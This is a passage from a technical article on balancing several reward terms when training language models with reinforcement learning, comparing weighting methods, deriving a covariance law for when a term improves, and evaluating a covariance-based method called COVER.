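| PAMA | Minimises a combined size, using rewards | 25.8 | 96.9 | 6.8 |
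| MGDA | Makes the combined gradient as short as possible | 54.1 | 100.0 | 95.9 |
| GradNorm | Balances gradient sizes and learning speeds | 67.5 | 92.1 | 77.2 |
| Nash-MTL | Treats the terms as parties in a bargain | 67.4 | 62.8 | 96.1 |
| FAMO | Evens out the rate of improvement | 48.5 | 99.8 | 98.7 |

Training with Tchebycheff shrank responses to one token, and training with PAMA lengthened them to the maximum. The model trained with the Lagrangian method followed instructions best but missed the method's 85 per cent target for conciseness. Linear weighting with equal weights looks good by comparison, but it didn't find the policy that maximised its own reward, the equally weighted sum of the three scores. Its sum was 2.31, while MGDA's was 2.50 and fixed weights of 0.55 for helpfulness, 0.25 for instructions and 0.20 for conciseness reached 2.56.

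For mathematics, the terms were again accuracy, clarity and conciseness. A response counted as clear if it contained a marked final answer and at least two numbered steps or words such as "first" and "then". Conciseness again meant being shorter than the running average. This average falls as responses get shorter, so the pressure to shorten never stops, unlike with the fixed limits in the earlier mathematics experiments. A model trained on conciseness alone ended up writing two tokens per response.

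Under linear weighting, a Qwen2.5 base model with 1.5 billion parameters went from 2 per cent accuracy on MATH-500 to a peak of about 50 per cent, then fell to 36 per cent. Clarity rose to 99 per cent, and responses shrank from 989 tokens to 113. The same model trained on accuracy alone ended at 53.5 per cent, 5.9 points below its peak, so most of the fall under linear weighting came from training on the other reward terms.

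Lu and Jiang count a run as showing cross-objective interference if one term falls clearly below its peak while another improves. They trained three models with each of the nine methods and one of their own. Of these 30 runs, 19 showed interference, and accuracy was always the term that fell. Eighteen of the 19 were on the two Qwen2.5 models. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, only linear weighting caused interference, while eight methods improved all three terms and the model learned nothing with PAMA.

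Larger models differed in the same way. Accuracy fell from 67 to 51 per cent in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, from 50 to 38 in Llama 3.1 and from 74 to 51 in Ministral, as their responses shrank to about 100 tokens. Accuracy in Qwen3-8B rose from 31 to 80 per cent, while responses shortened from about 1,900 tokens to 650. The choice of model affected the results more than the choice of method, at least among methods that produced any learning.

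Lu and Jiang offer a mathematical explanation for the difference. Training can stall at a poor solution if the model gives the best response too little probability, or if the gradients from different tokens cancel out. They can't test this directly because calculating the quantities involved would take too much computation for a model of this size. Lu and colleagues had earlier suggested that some models lack the capacity to improve further on one of the terms, or had already reached their limit on it before reinforcement learning.

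The gradients of the three terms rarely pointed in opposite directions, even where accuracy fell, which is a problem for methods that depend on detecting conflict between gradients. MGDA also favors small gradients, because it uses the shortest weighted combination. If two gradients are at right angles, with lengths 1 and 3, MGDA gives a weight of 0.9 to the first and 0.1 to the second. A term that is almost satisfied tends to have a small gradient, so MGDA may give most of the weight to terms that need the least improvement. It had the largest fall in accuracy on the Qwen2.5 base model, 42 points.

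### The covariance law

Whether a term improves depends on how its score varies together with the total. Let $s(o)$ be the total reward for response $o$, and consider a small training step from the current policy $\pi$, with a KL penalty that keeps the new policy close. By the formula for the best policy under such a penalty, the new policy is

$$\pi^+(o) = \frac{\pi(o)\, e^{\eta s(o)}}{Z}$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. When $\eta$ is small, $e^{\eta s(o)}$ is close to $1 + \eta s(o)$ and $Z$ is close to $1 + \eta \bar s$, where $\bar s$ is the average total. Therefore

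$$\pi^+(o) \approx \pi(o)\,\big[1 + \eta\,(s(o) - \bar s)\big].$$

Multiplying by the score on term $m$ and adding up over all responses gives the change in that term's average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^+}[r_m] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_m] \approx \eta \sum_o \pi(o)\, r_m(o)\,(s(o) - \bar s) = \eta\, \text{Cov}(r_m, s).$$

A term improves if responses with a higher total also tend to score higher on that term, and gets worse if they tend to score lower. For a weighted sum,

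$$\text{Cov}(r_m, s) = w_m \text{Var}(r_m) + \sum_{j \ne m} w_j\, \text{Cov}(r_m, r_j).$$

The first part is never negative. The second can outweigh it if the term conflicts with others that vary more.

Take the deliberating team's weights of 0.6 for factuality and 0.4 for coherence, with invented figures for how the scores vary. Suppose factuality has a variance of 0.01 and its covariance with coherence is −0.018. Then

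$$\text{Cov}(r_{\text{fact}}, s) = 0.6 \times 0.01 + 0.4 \times (-0.018) = -0.0012.$$

Factuality falls even though it has the larger weight. If coherence has a variance of 0.09, its covariance with the total is 0.0252, so it rises. The correlation between the two scores is −0.6 in this example, which is strong but not extreme. Factuality would need a weight above 0.643 to improve, and coherence would stop improving if factuality's weight were above 0.833. Both scores improve when factuality's weight is between those values.

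Ichihara and colleagues used this same covariance to measure a term's influence in the translation case. The terms in that variance-share calculation were uncorrelated, so a term's influence could be small but never negative.

### What the law doesn't predict

The law describes one small step. The covariances change as the policy changes, so a term can improve early in training and get worse later under the same weights.

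The law also failed to predict several declines in Lu and Jiang's own experiments. When they trained a model to write programs, the share of programs that passed their tests fell from 56.5 to 42.4 per cent, and program length fell from 73 tokens to 19. Yet the covariance between passing and the total was positive on average and almost never negative for any prompt. In a summarisation task, coverage of the reference summary fell from 0.241 to 0.054 even though its average covariance was positive. The law also failed in a safety task, where the helpfulness score rose from 0.39 to 0.72 even though its average covariance was very slightly negative.

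Lu and Jiang's best example is the word-count score for helpfulness on IFEval. Its covariance was negative for 42 per cent of prompts, far more than for any other term. Only this score and conciseness, which started at its maximum, declined. But the word-count score's average covariance was slightly positive, so the law predicted a small improvement.

Lu and Jiang attribute these failures to the law being local. That can't be the whole explanation, because a long series of small steps with positive covariance should still add up to an improvement. A more likely reason is that the derivation treats each prompt separately, but a network uses the same parameters for all of them. If every response to a hard problem is wrong, accuracy doesn't vary, so its covariance for that problem is zero. Training still rewards the shorter responses, and the model can then start writing less on problems it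 would otherwise have solved.

### Raising a weight when the covariance is low

Lu and Jiang turned the law into a tenth method, COVER. It keeps a running average $\bar c_m$ of the covariance between each term and the weight that its response receives in the update. If the average falls below a target $c_m^*$, COVER raises that term's nominal weight:

$$\log w_m \leftarrow \log w_m + 0.05 \, \max(0,\; c_m^* - \bar c_m).$$

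COVER never lowers a weight, but when it raises one, the others become a smaller share of the total. If every term meets its target, training continues with an ordinary weighted sum. The next table shows the effect of the accuracy target on the Qwen2.5 base model, averaged over three runs.

| Target | Final accuracy | Fall from peak | Final share of weight | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (linear) | 35.8 | 14.9 | 33 | 116 |
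| 0.15 | 35.1 | 16.5 | 38 | 106 |
| 0.20 | 38.9 | 12.8 | 46 | 118 |
| 0.30 | 38.3 | 11.7 | 61 | 142 |
| 0.40 | 43.5 | 10.1 | 74 | 189 |

The running average for accuracy was usually between 0.05 and 0.16, so a target of 0.15 changed little. Targets of 0.20 or more were out of reach, so COVER raised the weight on accuracy at every step. At those settings, it works more like a schedule that steadily increases one weight than a controller that responds to problems. A run with a high fixed weight on accuracy would show whether using the covariance helps, but Lu and Jiang compared COVER with unequal fixed weights only on IFEval. There, COVER scored 71.4 per cent on instruction following, slightly better than the 67.6 per cent from a run with the weights fixed at COVER's averages.

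In single runs on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, accuracy fell 20 points from its peak with linear weighting and 4 points with COVER. In programming, COVER raised the final pass rate from 42.4 to 47.5 per cent but lowered conciseness from 86.4 to 72.0. COVER did not prevent the collapse in summarisation, where coverage fell by nearly half within ten steps, before the weight had risen much.

The right target also depends on the model. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, a target of 0.10 raised final accuracy from 29.9 to 44.9 per cent. With a target of 0.40, the best setting for the smaller model, accuracy after 210 steps was 16.0 per cent, compared with 30.7 for linear weighting. When Lu and Jiang repeated the mathematics experiments with GRPO, COVER did about as well as linear weighting on every model, including the two Qwen2.5 models where accuracy still fell.
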